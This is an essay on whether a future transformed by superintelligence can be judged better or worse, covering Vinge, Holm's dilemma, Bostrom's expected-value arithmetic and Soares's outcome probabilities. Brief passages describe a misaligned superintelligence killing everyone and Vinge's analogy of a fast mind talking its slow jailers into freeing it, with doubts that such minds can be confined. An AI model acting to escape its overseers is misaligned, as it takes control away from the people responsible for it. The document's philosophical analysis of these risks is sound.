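# Can a future transformed by superintelligence be judged better or worse when its details cannot be known?

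## What superintelligence would change and what we cannot know about it

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Writers disagree about when it might arrive and whether it would treat us well, but most expect it to change almost everything. People hold strong views on whether a future with superintelligence would be better or worse than one without it, yet some of them also say that nobody can know what that future would contain.

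The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that a superintelligence would cure all diseases and reverse ageing if it shared human aims. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he imagines doctors regrowing the lost neurons of a patient with Alzheimer's disease, and governments taking advice that helps them avoid wars. He grants in the same paper that a superintelligence with the wrong aims could kill everyone.

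People who claim that a future with superintelligence is unknowable usually use the word "singularity" for the supposed point at which superintelligence changes the world so much that earlier ways of predicting it fail. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg lists nine meanings of the word, including accelerating growth and infinite progress in a finite time, which few people defend. He calls the meaning relevant here the "prediction horizon" and cites Vernor Vinge for it.

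### Vinge's wall and the goldfish

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years (*The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge 1993). He took part of his argument from the statistician I. J. Good, who had pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again.

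Vinge also argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can try out solutions in their heads, while natural selection tries them out on living animals. He thought that machines able to run these trials faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

Vinge recognized that speed alone would not make the result incomprehensible. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what kind. He suggested that running a dog's mind at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog life would probably not produce a single human insight. By his account, science fiction writers were the first to meet the problem. When they tried to write specific stories about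 what technology would do, they found "an opaque wall across the future". In *Singular Visionary*, a magazine interview published two years later (Kelly, 1995), he said more bluntly that he chose the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

Although Vinge claimed that the future after superintelligence was unknowable, he did not quite treat it that way. His 1993 essay often discusses what that future might hold, including human extinction, very long lives and minds that communicate much faster than speech allows.

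In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did so, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Much of the argument concerned Vinge's claim that we would understand posthumans, the beings that come after or grow out of us, about as well as goldfish understand people. He still used the comparison ten years later. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* records that he told an interviewer that a goldfish could not understand the conversation they were having.

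Hanson replied that the gap between goldfish and humans is a poor model for the gap between humans and posthumans. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem to have no abstract thought at all. Humans have general language and fairly developed sciences of mind, so they can grasp the outline of a mind more capable than their own if somebody explains it in enough detail. Groups of people already understand and manage things too complex for any single member. Hanson saw no absolute barrier to understanding the future, only the same uncertainty among many possibilities that people have always faced, perhaps somewhat greater.

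Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the debate on the list, considered the same analogy from the insect's side. He observed that insects probably do not "understand" anything, so it is unfair to test them on understanding humans. But they do have a working model of their surroundings, which includes humans. A butterfly avoids large animals, which helps protect it from people who would like to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches have lived off humanity for a very long time. Insects predict people fairly well at the level of detail that matters to them. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to following their thoughts.

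Finney's point is good but weaker than it seems, because we see only the insects whose habits happened to work. A rule like "avoid large animals" doesn't help an insect anticipate insecticide, and the beetles that insecticide killed had models of the world too. Hanson's reply goes further, because it concerns what a mind can come to understand when it tries. But it shows only that an explanation could succeed, and before the singularity there is nobody who can give one.

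Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and retreated to a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought this version very credible, though his intuition still favoured the strong one. He also said that if the change came gradually, speculating about superhumans would be a matter of life and death, which seems inconsistent with the view that such speculation is hopeless. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the list, said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found little to object to in the milder phrase. They still disagreed about timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept changes beyond our imagining over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

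Vinge still used the strong wording in an interview after he retired from teaching, when he told Blaschke that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". Readers are thus likely to come across the strong claim, although he could defend only the mild one when pressed.

### Six things that may be unknown

"Less understandable" could refer to at least six different things that we would fail to understand. An argument that resolves the problem for one of them may not resolve it for another.

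The details of events are the least troubling unknown. Nobody can say when the last case of malaria will occur, or which city will be the largest in 2100. That would be true without superintelligence, and judgments about whether the century went well seldom depend on such details.

The means that agents will use are a separate matter, since a person can be fairly sure of the result without knowing the method. In his essay, Vinge imagines that your jailers think a million times more slowly than you do and let you communicate with them a little. He is confident that over the years you would hit on some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free, though he has no idea what the advice would be.

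He can be confident because he takes for granted that the prisoner wants to get out. A superintelligence's goals may be in doubt. Good proposed that we treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. We cannot tell from a superintelligence's cleverness whether it would follow this rule. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the aims of the people who build it and their skill at passing those aims on.

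Superintelligence might also change what life is like. Vinge imagined minds whose parts could be copied and merged, and whose self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. Someone could describe such a life with perfect accuracy and still not know how it feels or how it compares with ordinary human life. More forecasting would not help, because we lack a way to compare lives of very different kinds.

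There are some possibilities that nobody has conceived of, a condition philosophers call unawareness. A careful Roman who listed every threat to the city would have left out nuclear weapons. He had no concept of them, so he could not have assigned them even a low probability.

Last, people may not know what is truly good. In the 1995 interview, Vinge wondered what would happen to a person whose mind kept growing until it was a million times larger. He thought it sounded like death, comparing the old self to a thimble of dye tipped into a bathtub and eventually into the Atlantic, while Kelly thought it sounded like birth. They agree about the facts, so no discovery about the future could settle which of them is right. At the end of the 1993 essay, Vinge similarly suggests that the new era is "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate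 minds that stay the same. If he is right, the problem lies in our values and would remain even if we knew the complete history of the next thousand years.

### Better than what?

A net judgment is a verdict that a future, after weighing any losses against any gains, is better or worse than a stated alternative, called the baseline. People often leave out the baseline.

Suppose that in 2100 superintelligent machines run the world gently. People live to 100 in good health, poverty is gone, and no human vote can overrule the machines on anything important. The person judging this future cares about health and comfort, and also a good deal about self-government.

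This future looks better than the present. Worldwide life expectancy is about 73 years and many people are poor, so the judge might reasonably think the gains worth the loss of control. But if, without superintelligence, ordinary medicine and economic growth would have raised life expectancy to 95 and ended poverty by the same date, with humans still in charge, then superintelligence would have added five years of life at the expense of self-government. The same judge should then call this future worse than the one without superintelligence. It would still be far better than extinction, as long as the lives in it are worth living.

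The invented future was the same in each of those verdicts. Two people who disagree about whether it is "good" may only be comparing it with different things.

The middle baseline is the right one for most purposes, because nobody has the option of staying in the present. It is also the hardest to use, because it is itself a forecast, and the 95 years used above were made up. Bostrom stresses that going without superintelligence is no "risk-free baseline", because 170,000 people die every day and humanity would still face dangers from other powerful technologies. Critics who compare the hazards of superintelligence with a safe and steady world are therefore using a baseline that isn't available. Enthusiasts who credit superintelligence with every cure of the coming century make the opposite mistake, because they assume that nobody would have found any of those cures without it.

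### Judging a future and judging an action

Actions are harder to judge than the futures considered so far, because the person deciding does not know which future will follow. Building or banning a superintelligence only makes some futures more likely and others less likely.

Two standard ideas, credence and expected value, deal with uncertainty about outcomes. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. A credence of 0.9 in rain means being 90% confident that it will rain. To calculate expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by our credence that it will happen, then add up the results. LibreTexts' *Probability and Decision Making Value and Utility* describes expected value as a weighted average, and the Stanford entry applies the same averaging to acts,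 so an act scores well when it makes good outcomes likely.

Bostrom's 2026 paper has a simple case. Without superintelligence, he supposes, the average person alive today has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence also carries some probability *x* of killing everyone at once. If *x* is 10%, the expected remaining life after a launch is 0.9 × 1,400 + 0.1 × 0, or 1,260 years. Launching beats not launching whenever

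(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The general version allows for the quality of life as well as its length. Write *m*₀ for the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ for the risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ stand for how good a year of life is in each case. A person's expected quality-adjusted life is then *q*₀/*m*₀ without a launch and (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ with one, so a launch comes out ahead when

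*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁ / (*q*₁*m*₀).

The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, with no change in quality, the threshold would drop to about 33%.

The 97% figure is the risk below which a launch raises the life expectancy of people now living. It does not show that anyone should accept such a risk. Bostrom counts only existing people, so someone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent could reach the opposite verdict from the same credences and baseline. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that judging which timeline is best all things considered would mean weighing other important factors too.

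Others reject the verdict outright. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban, regard doom as almost certain. They disagree with Bostrom partly about how likely doom is, since his own inequality implies that we should not launch if *x* is 99%.

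Even if we knew the expected value of an action, that might not settle whether we should take it. Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill separates two claims about the far future, one about how much value our actions have and the other about what we should do. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting the inference from the first to the second, which relies on the idea that huge stakes make ordinary moral rules negligible. For example, a company might be right that launching its machine has the highest expected value for everyone alive, but the people it never asked could still object that it had no right to take the gamble.

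## The argument that an unknowable future cannot be judged

The bioethicist Søren Holm argues in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* (*European Review*, 2016) that enthusiasts for the singularity make two incompatible claims. They say that it will change the world beyond anything we can understand, and that it will be good. Holm argues that they have to give up one of them.

### Holm's dilemma

The argument runs like this:

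1. The future beyond the singularity is either opaque to us or transparent.
2. If it is opaque, nobody can say anything for it or against it.
3. If it is transparent, we can judge it as we judge other changes, but then it is no radical break.
4. The enthusiasts want it to be a radical break, and they also want to recommend it.

Suppose an enthusiast promises that life after the singularity will be wonderful. A sceptic asks whether people will still have friends, and the enthusiast answers that words like "friend" will no longer apply. It is then hard to see why the word "wonderful" would still apply. If the enthusiast says instead that people will have friends, live for centuries and never fall ill, the sceptic can assess that claim. But the enthusiast then has to weigh gains against losses in the ordinary way, which for Holm includes comparing welfare across species.

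Holm attributes a belief in opacity to singularity theorists in general, but some of them don't hold it. Ray Kurzweil, one of the best known, compares the singularity to a black hole in the *Epilogue* (2005) to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He writes that it is hard to see past the edge of either, but that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without entering one. He thinks we can have "meaningful insights" into the singularity in the same way. The comparison is optimistic, since physicists could rely on a tested theory of gravity and no such theory exists for superintelligence.

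How much an event changes the world is a different matter from how well we can foresee it. Holm therefore seems wrong on the point he would make to Kurzweil, that a singularity we can see into is no radical break. An asteroid that killed every human being would be about as radical a break as there could be, and it would be easy to describe and judge. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing-list post, made nearly the same point to someone who had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. He objected that this definition would make the singularity depend on who was looking. If he found a way to predict something about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even with progress exploding around him. He suggested calling the limit of prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosion.

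Holm's claim that nobody can recommend an opaque future is harder to fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast, tried to recommend one in the discussion that Hanson organized in 1998. He admitted that he could not model the singularity but was still fairly sure that it was good. He reasoned that superintelligent beings would be better than we are at working out what is truly good, and more likely to act on it. If they exterminated us, he argued, they would have reasons that we would accept if we were as intelligent as they were. He added that all this assumes moral questions have true answers, and that otherwise he might be "suicidally wrong". Vinge replied that he found the essay appealing and distrusted it for that reason. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and inevitable, and Vinge observed that many successful ideologies have combined these two claims, whether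 or not they were true.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the premise that very intelligent minds act on moral truth, which is a claim about what such minds will want. The argument needs no other details about the future, so it looks like a counterexample to Holm, but Yudkowsky was judging a future he thought he knew one thing about. He has since come to expect nearly the opposite of that premise.

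### The blank at the end of the branch

Holm also makes his point with decision trees. A decision tree is a diagram with a branch for each option. Each branch splits into the possible results, with a probability for each, and at the tip of every branch the person deciding writes down how good that result would be. She then works back from the tips to find the expected value of each option. Holm says she has nothing to write at the tip of a branch that ends in the singularity.

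Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and a future without superintelligence has a value of 50. Building superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of leading to a singularity with value *v*. The expected value of building it is then 0.1 × 0 + 0.9*v*, or 0.9*v*, which cannot be calculated without a value for *v*. No number is a neutral substitute. Using 0 would mean that life after the singularity is no better than extinction, and using 50 would mean that it is exactly as good as the future without superintelligence.

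She may not need a number for *v*, though. Building is the better choice if *v* is more than about 56, so she only needs to know whether it is. If the chance of extinction were 99%, building would be better only if *v* were more than 5,000, a hundred times the value of the future she would be giving up. If she is confident that no future could be that much better, she can refuse to build without knowing anything else about the future that building might bring.

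Holm could correctly answer that an upper limit on *v* is already knowledge about the singularity. Somebody who thinks the future might hold trillions of happy beings would not accept a limit of 5,000. But this is much less knowledge than a description of posthuman life, and people might plausibly have it.

The other branch is less certain than the example suggests, because a future that starts without superintelligence may not stay that way. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because the military and economic advantages of each advance are so great that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. If he is right, declining to build superintelligence only postpones the singularity, and both branches lead to a future whose details we cannot know.

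### Whether ignorance favours what we have

Holm concludes that someone who cannot estimate the value of the singularity is not irrational to keep what we have, and that nobody can accuse such a person of status quo bias. He had some reason to care about the accusation, because Bostrom and Ord (2006) had quoted an earlier essay of his in *The Reversal Test*. That essay questioned whether a general improvement in height, strength or intelligence would benefit anyone, and they suggested that views like this might come partly from a bias against the new.

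Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their evidence includes a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with the reliable supply preferred to keep it, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% preferred to keep their own service, and only 6% wanted the reliable one.

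Their remedy, the reversal test, applies to people who object to changing some quantity, such as human intelligence. Someone who thinks raising it would be bad should consider whether lowering it would also be bad. If he thinks it would, he is claiming that the present level happens to be better than anything on either side of it. Few levels can have this property, so he owes an explanation, and without one we may suspect bias.

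The test does not work well against Holm, partly because it is unclear what the reverse of a singularity would be. Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive when the change is very large, and few changes could be larger than a singularity. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in a narrower range of circumstances than they recognized. Holm argues more simply that bias is a mistake in judging the options, so a person who has no way of judging one of them has not misjudged it. He seems to be right.

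However, that only permits us to keep what we have, and gives us no reason to prefer it. Suppose a stranger offers to swap your house for whatever is behind a locked door. Most people would refuse and think it foolish to accept, because they know that most things that fit behind a door are worth less than a house, and that strangers who propose odd bargains are often cheats. If you knew none of this, it would no longer be obvious what is wrong with accepting.

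Bostrom and Ord reach a similar conclusion about uncertainty in general. A change may turn out much better than anyone expected, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. The example shows that unknown benefits can be real, though we are hardly neutral judges of it because we already enjoy those benefits. Bostrom and Ord also assume that somebody can form expectations about gains and losses, which Holm denies. If he is right, nobody can show which are larger, so ignorance is no argument for either the status quo or change.

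One might reply that we should wait, because we can always build superintelligence later but can never unbuild it. This is a good reason to wait under ordinary ignorance, since we might learn something in the meantime. But if the singularity is opaque in principle, we will learn nothing about it by waiting. The claim that we could never unbuild superintelligence is also a claim about what the future would be like after the singularity, so anyone who relies on it is no longer assuming total ignorance.

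The philosopher David Roden starts from much the same ignorance but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) describes a "posthuman impasse". We have a duty to assess what our technology may lead to, including posthumans, but they might be so unlike us that we could not assess their lives. Ignoring them would be irresponsible because the stakes are so high. He thinks the only way to evaluate the posthuman condition would be to witness posthumans emerging, and he concludes that we have an interest in making them or becoming them.

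Roden calls this result "somewhat paradoxical", and his argument depends heavily on the word "interest". A person who finds a strange mushroom has an interest in knowing whether it is poisonous, but that is a poor reason to eat it. Knowledge helps only if we get it while we can still act on it. Roden's reasoning would be much stronger if people could make a few posthumans without committing the rest of the world to the outcome, but Vinge, for one, thought that confining such minds was impractical.

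### Knowledge that cannot be had

In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Bostrom separated three ideas that people conflate under the word "singularity": extremely rapid progress, the creation of superintelligence, and unpredictability. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because doing so tends to create a mental block.

Bostrom pointed out that unpredictability is a very strong claim. It means that nobody can ever have knowledge of the world after the singularity, which is much more than saying that we have little of it now. If the claim is true, trying to learn about that world is a waste of time. Bostrom concluded that a person who really believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, or to give the first superintelligence kind aims rather than cruel ones, since she could not anticipate how her actions would affect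 the world after it.

This falls short as a refutation. Bostrom has described the unwelcome consequences of believing in unpredictability, but a belief can have unwelcome consequences and still be true. A doctor who tells a patient that no treatment will help may still be right, even though the patient would then have no reason to take the pills.

The argument does succeed against people who, like Vinge, believe the future is unpredictable and try to steer it anyway. In *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that we have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and can make things happen in ways less hostile to us, though he admitted that we may not know which nudge is right. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list in 1998, Vinge ranked several scenarios by likelihood, with a very sudden takeoff first and no singularity second, while joking that he had no business speculating.

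Holm can accept Bostrom's conclusion more easily, because he is not trying to bring about a better singularity. But the conclusion also limits what he can argue. If nobody can say anything for or against an opaque future, a critic cannot say that a careless laboratory is more likely to ruin it than a careful one.

People who are unsure whether the future is unpredictable can still have a reason to prefer one choice to another. Suppose we must choose between a careful and a careless way of building superintelligence. If we can predict nothing about what follows, we have no reason to prefer either, but if we can predict even a little, we have a reason to be careful. So if we don't know which is true, we should be careful. This reasoning does not settle whether to build superintelligence at all. If its effects are wholly unpredictable, that choice is between an unknown future and a more familiar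 one, so our ignorance does not apply equally to both options.

Directly refuting the claim that the future is unpredictable requires making predictions about it, and Bostrom offered a few. He expected a superintelligence to start colonizing space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he thought economics would help predict their behavior. He also proposed the "track hypothesis", that the future will tend towards whatever its makers value most. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the same discussion, added limits from physics and computer science. For example, nobody will build a machine that copies unknown quantum states, however intelligent they are, because quantum mechanics rules it out.

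These predictions may well be correct, and if so the strongest form of unpredictability is false. But most of them do little to help us judge whether the future would be better or worse overall. A colonizing wave might bring happy people or empty factories, and the impossibility of copying quantum states is compatible with almost any kind of life. Nielsen admitted that his limits were arguably not very interesting and that he was not sure how much we could say about future social and political institutions. Only the track hypothesis bears directly on how good the future would be, and it depends on who the makers are and whether they succeed.

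Even an excellent forecast would give us no reason to try to change the future if our choices made no difference to it. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel uses "Transcension" to mean a fundamental change in life and mind, whether quick or slow. He describes three ways it might go. There may be many different end states, with our present choices helping to decide which one we get. Mind and reality may settle into the same basic state whatever we do. Or we may join a realm that other minds already occupy, and how we arrive may make no significant difference to it.

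If our choices help to decide the end state, we have to compare kinds of future, because some may be better than a world without the change and others worse. If only one end state is possible, or if other minds have already settled which one we get, Goertzel thinks the only ethical question left is whether that state is better than what we would probably have otherwise, and so whether we should seek or avoid it. He said he had no idea how to assess the probabilities of these three cases. He also insisted that none of these questions can be discussed seriously until somebody defines a "positive" outcome.

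Goertzel's distinction shows that Bostrom's conclusion can hold even if the future is knowable. If the world will settle into the same state whichever superintelligence we build, we could foresee that state perfectly and it would still give us no reason to prefer one design to another. The years before the world reached that state would still matter to the people who lived through them.

### Opaque in some respects

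Holm's choice between opaque and transparent leaves out the usual case, in which we can see part of a thing but not all of it. Nielsen treated predictability as a matter of degree. On his account, calling an event predictable means only that we do not give every possible outcome the same probability. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely.

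A patient having a tumour removed under anaesthetic knows almost nothing about what the surgeon will do. She can still judge that the operation is worth having, because she wants the tumour gone and has good reason to think it will be when she wakes up. Finney (1998) defended a similar position when he compared us to ants that predict a few simple things about people. But the patient, unlike the ants, also has to know that what she can predict is what matters.

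People disagree about what matters in judging the singularity. Bostrom mentioned a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. We could not say what it would look like or how the pleasure would feel, but if pleasure is the only good thing, we would know that no universe could be better. Goertzel is repelled by almost the same universe, because it might be one endless wave of joy with no intelligence, life or humanity left. He would want growth and freedom of choice to count as well. So a hedonist could know enough about a future to judge it even if Goertzel did not.

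Once we had decided what matters, we would need evidence that the future will contain it. The patient can ask how the surgeon's earlier patients fared, but there have been no earlier singularities, so our evidence has to be indirect. We would also need to know what would happen in the same respects without superintelligence, just as the patient has a fair idea of what the tumour will do if she leaves it alone.

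The features we cannot foresee must also matter too little to reverse our judgment. Suppose the features we can foresee make a future better than the baseline by 100 units. If the hidden features could add or subtract at most 20, we can confidently call that future better. If they could add or subtract 1,000, we cannot, unless we have some reason to expect the hidden goods to make up for the hidden evils.

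Vinge suggests in *Technological Singularity* that a posthuman world could still use minds of about human ability as parts of larger machines. Some would only process signals. Others would be quite humanlike, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. People outside the machines might meanwhile be healthy and live as long as they liked. If we foresaw only how well those people lived, we would miss what might be most of the minds in the world.

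He then imagines getting everything we could hope for. Humans become their own successors, those who prefer to stay as they are are treated kindly, and nobody has to die. He finds that this world fits many of our happiest dreams from one angle but looks much like his worst case from another. More foresight would not settle which angle is right.

He had no such trouble with human extinction, which he listed at once when he asked how bad the posthuman era could be. Roden is more cautious. He says we cannot assume that a world with posthumans but no humans would be worse than one with humans but no posthumans, because we may be unable to judge posthuman lives fairly. His doubt applies only if other conscious beings replace us. If superintelligence left a world with no conscious beings, there would be no unfamiliar lives to assess, and we could compare that world with the baseline without knowing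 anything else about it.

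## How a net judgment can be made without the details

We can value all futures without conscious beings as a single class, without knowing which one would occur. Within that class, the Earth might end up covered in ice or solar panels, and machines might spread to other stars or rust in place.

The same approach can work for classes with people in them, though it takes some arithmetic. We divide the possible futures into outcome categories, such as extinction, dystopia and widespread flourishing. We then calculate the expected value as usual, using each category's probability and the average value of its members, and compare it with the baseline. If *p*₁ is the probability of the first category and *v*₁ its average value, and so on up to category *n*, superintelligence is a better prospect than a baseline of value *b* whenever

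*p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ > *b*.

The baseline is also a forecast, so *b* is the same kind of total, calculated from the possible futures of a world without superintelligence.

### Why the details drop out

Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of excellent future. People live on planets in one, which has a value of 8, and as software in the other, which has a value of 12. If an excellent future has a probability of 30%, each kind has a probability of 15%, and together they add 0.15 × 8 + 0.15 × 12 = 3 to the total. Using their average value of 10 gives the same result, 0.30 × 10 = 3. A car insurer uses an average in the same way when it sets a premium without knowing which drivers will crash.

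The average can differ greatly from the value of a typical member, though. Suppose a category contains 100 equally likely futures, of which 99 are worth 1 and the last is worth 1,000. The average is about 11, but anyone who judged the category by a typical member would estimate it at 1. Insurers avoid this mistake by looking at past claims. Superintelligence has no such record, so any estimate of the average has to rest on an argument that accounts for the rare futures that are much better or worse than the rest.

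The method works only under three conditions. The categories must cover every possible future without overlapping, so they must include a catch-all for futures that nobody has described. We also need to know each category's average value well enough to use it. Finally, the baseline must be on the same scale as these averages, which assumes that we can compare very different lives.

One way to build such a scale is to fix two points and use gambles to place everything else. Extinction is 0 and the baseline is 1. An excellent future is worth 10 if a 10% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as getting the baseline for certain. A dystopia is worth −10 if a coin toss between it and the excellent future is exactly as good as extinction. These comparisons are hard, but a person can attempt them without knowing what the buildings would look like, as long as she has some idea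 of what would make a future excellent.

### When the likelier outcome is the bad one

Take those four values and suppose that superintelligence has a 30% chance of leading to an excellent future, a 65% chance of causing extinction and a 5% chance of producing a dystopia. The expected value is

0.30 × 10 + 0.65 × 0 + 0.05 × (−10) = 2.5.

That beats the baseline of 1, even though there is a 70% chance of an outcome worse than the baseline. This is because an excellent future would be 9 better than the baseline, while extinction would be only 1 worse.

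Now suppose the dystopia is worth −100 instead of −10, with all the probabilities unchanged. The expected value falls to 3 − 5, or −2, which is worse than both the baseline and certain extinction. The verdict changes when the dystopia's value reaches −40.

There is a simple rule for the case with one good outcome and one bad one. If the good outcome has probability *p* and gains *g* over the baseline, and the bad one loses *l*, the gamble is worth taking when

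*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If the gain from success and the loss from failure are the same size, the chance of success has to be more than 50% for the bet to be worth taking. If the gain is nine times the loss, anything above 10% is enough. If the loss is nine times the gain, even 85% is too low. So someone may have reason to accept the bet on superintelligence even if they think it will probably end badly, or to refuse it even if they think it will probably go well.

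Rough limits may be enough in place of exact values, as with the blank at the end of Holm's branch. With the same probabilities, suppose we know only that an excellent future is worth at least 8 and that a dystopia is no worse than −20. The total is then at least 2.4 − 1, or 1.4, which still beats the baseline. But if the excellent future could be worth anything from 5 to 50 and the dystopia anything from −10 to −200, the total could be between −8.5 and 14.5. Holm would then be right that we cannot give a verdict, at least until somebody narrows the ranges.

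### The sizes of the best and worst futures

Suffering may matter more than happiness. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives suffering about four to ten times as much weight, after allowing for his uncertainty about which moral view is correct. He has also argued that the very worst world would be much worse than the very best world would be good.

Uncertainty about morality can easily produce a ratio like this. Suppose someone is 90% confident that suffering and happiness matter equally, and 10% confident that suffering matters 50 times as much. On average, she gives suffering 5.9 times the weight of happiness (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50), even though she thinks the second view is probably wrong.

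Under MacAskill's range, a dystopia with as much suffering as the excellent future has happiness would be worth between −40 and −100 in the earlier example. At −40 the gamble equals the baseline, and at −100 it is worse. MacAskill is still hopeful about the future because he thinks very good outcomes are much more likely than very bad ones. If he is right, the 5% chance of dystopia may be too high. With a 1% chance of dystopia and a 69% chance of extinction, the expected value is 2 even if the dystopia is worth −100.

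A few philosophers reject the ratio and hold that no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering. On their view, the chance of an excellent future cannot justify a gamble that makes extreme suffering more likely. They need not oppose superintelligence, however, because terrible suffering already exists and they would have to ask which course leads to less of it.

How good or bad a future would be also depends on how many beings it contains. A dystopia spread over a thousand planets might be a thousand times as bad as one confined to Earth. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, a small chance of a very large future can contribute more to the total than everything else combined.

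MacAskill applies similar arithmetic to the good side. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as it could feasibly be. Removing all risk to survival would raise the chance of that future by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

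He does this while advising people to assume that they have "almost no idea" what the best futures would look like. He can do so because he and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote part of the series with him, define a best feasible future by its rank, as the one we would get if things went better than in 99.99% of the cases we consider possible. This definition doesn't require a description of the best futures, but somebody still has to defend the 10% figure. If surviving futures were half as good as they could be, improving them would be worth only four times as much as ensuring survival.

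### Letting tiny probabilities decide

Someone could propose that superintelligence has a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the galaxy with suffering, and that such a galaxy would be worth −1 trillion. This would add −1,000 to the total and outweigh every other number in the example. Someone else could reverse the verdict by proposing an equally unlikely paradise. It seems absurd to judge the future by whichever story has the bigger number, particularly as nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance of such a thing from a one-in-a-trillion chance.

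One remedy is to ignore any category with a probability below some threshold, such as 1%, but this makes the answer depend on how we draw the categories. In the example with a dystopia worth −100, a 5% chance of it counts and the total is −2. If we divide the dystopias into ten kinds with a probability of 0.5% each, none of them counts and the total rises to 3, even though we have learned nothing new about the future.

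Another argument suggests that small probabilities should sometimes decide the overall judgment. Suppose we are certain of a good future, and someone offers to make it ten times as good in exchange for multiplying its probability by 0.99. This looks like a good trade, and so does each repetition of it. After 2,000 trades, we have about two chances in a billion of something unimaginably good. If each trade was an improvement, this gamble should be better than the original certainty. Few people would accept that conclusion, but it is hard to say which trade we should have refused.

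One solution is to put a limit on value, so that futures cannot keep getting ten times better. If nothing could be worse than −1,000, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe could subtract no more than a millionth of a point from the expected total. A limit seems more promising than a threshold, though it oddly implies that a second galaxy of tortured people would hardly matter once there was a first.

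The dispute may matter less for superintelligence than elsewhere. Many people who study the subject give the extreme outcomes chances of several percent, and a 5% chance of disaster is a familiar kind of risk, like that of a dangerous operation.

### Seven classes from utopia to dystopia

In 2022 Nate Soares, prompted by Rob Bensinger, estimated the probabilities of seven classes of future under each of four scenarios: humans build superintelligence with the right aims, humans never build it, a random alien species takes over with its own superintelligence, or humans build one with the wrong aims. The table shows his figures, converted from odds to percentages, for a version of the second scenario in which no aliens interfere. He warned that all his numbers were rough and unstable.

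| Class | What belongs in it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the value the future could have had | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilizations | 68% |
| Pretty good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
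| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Close to 0 |

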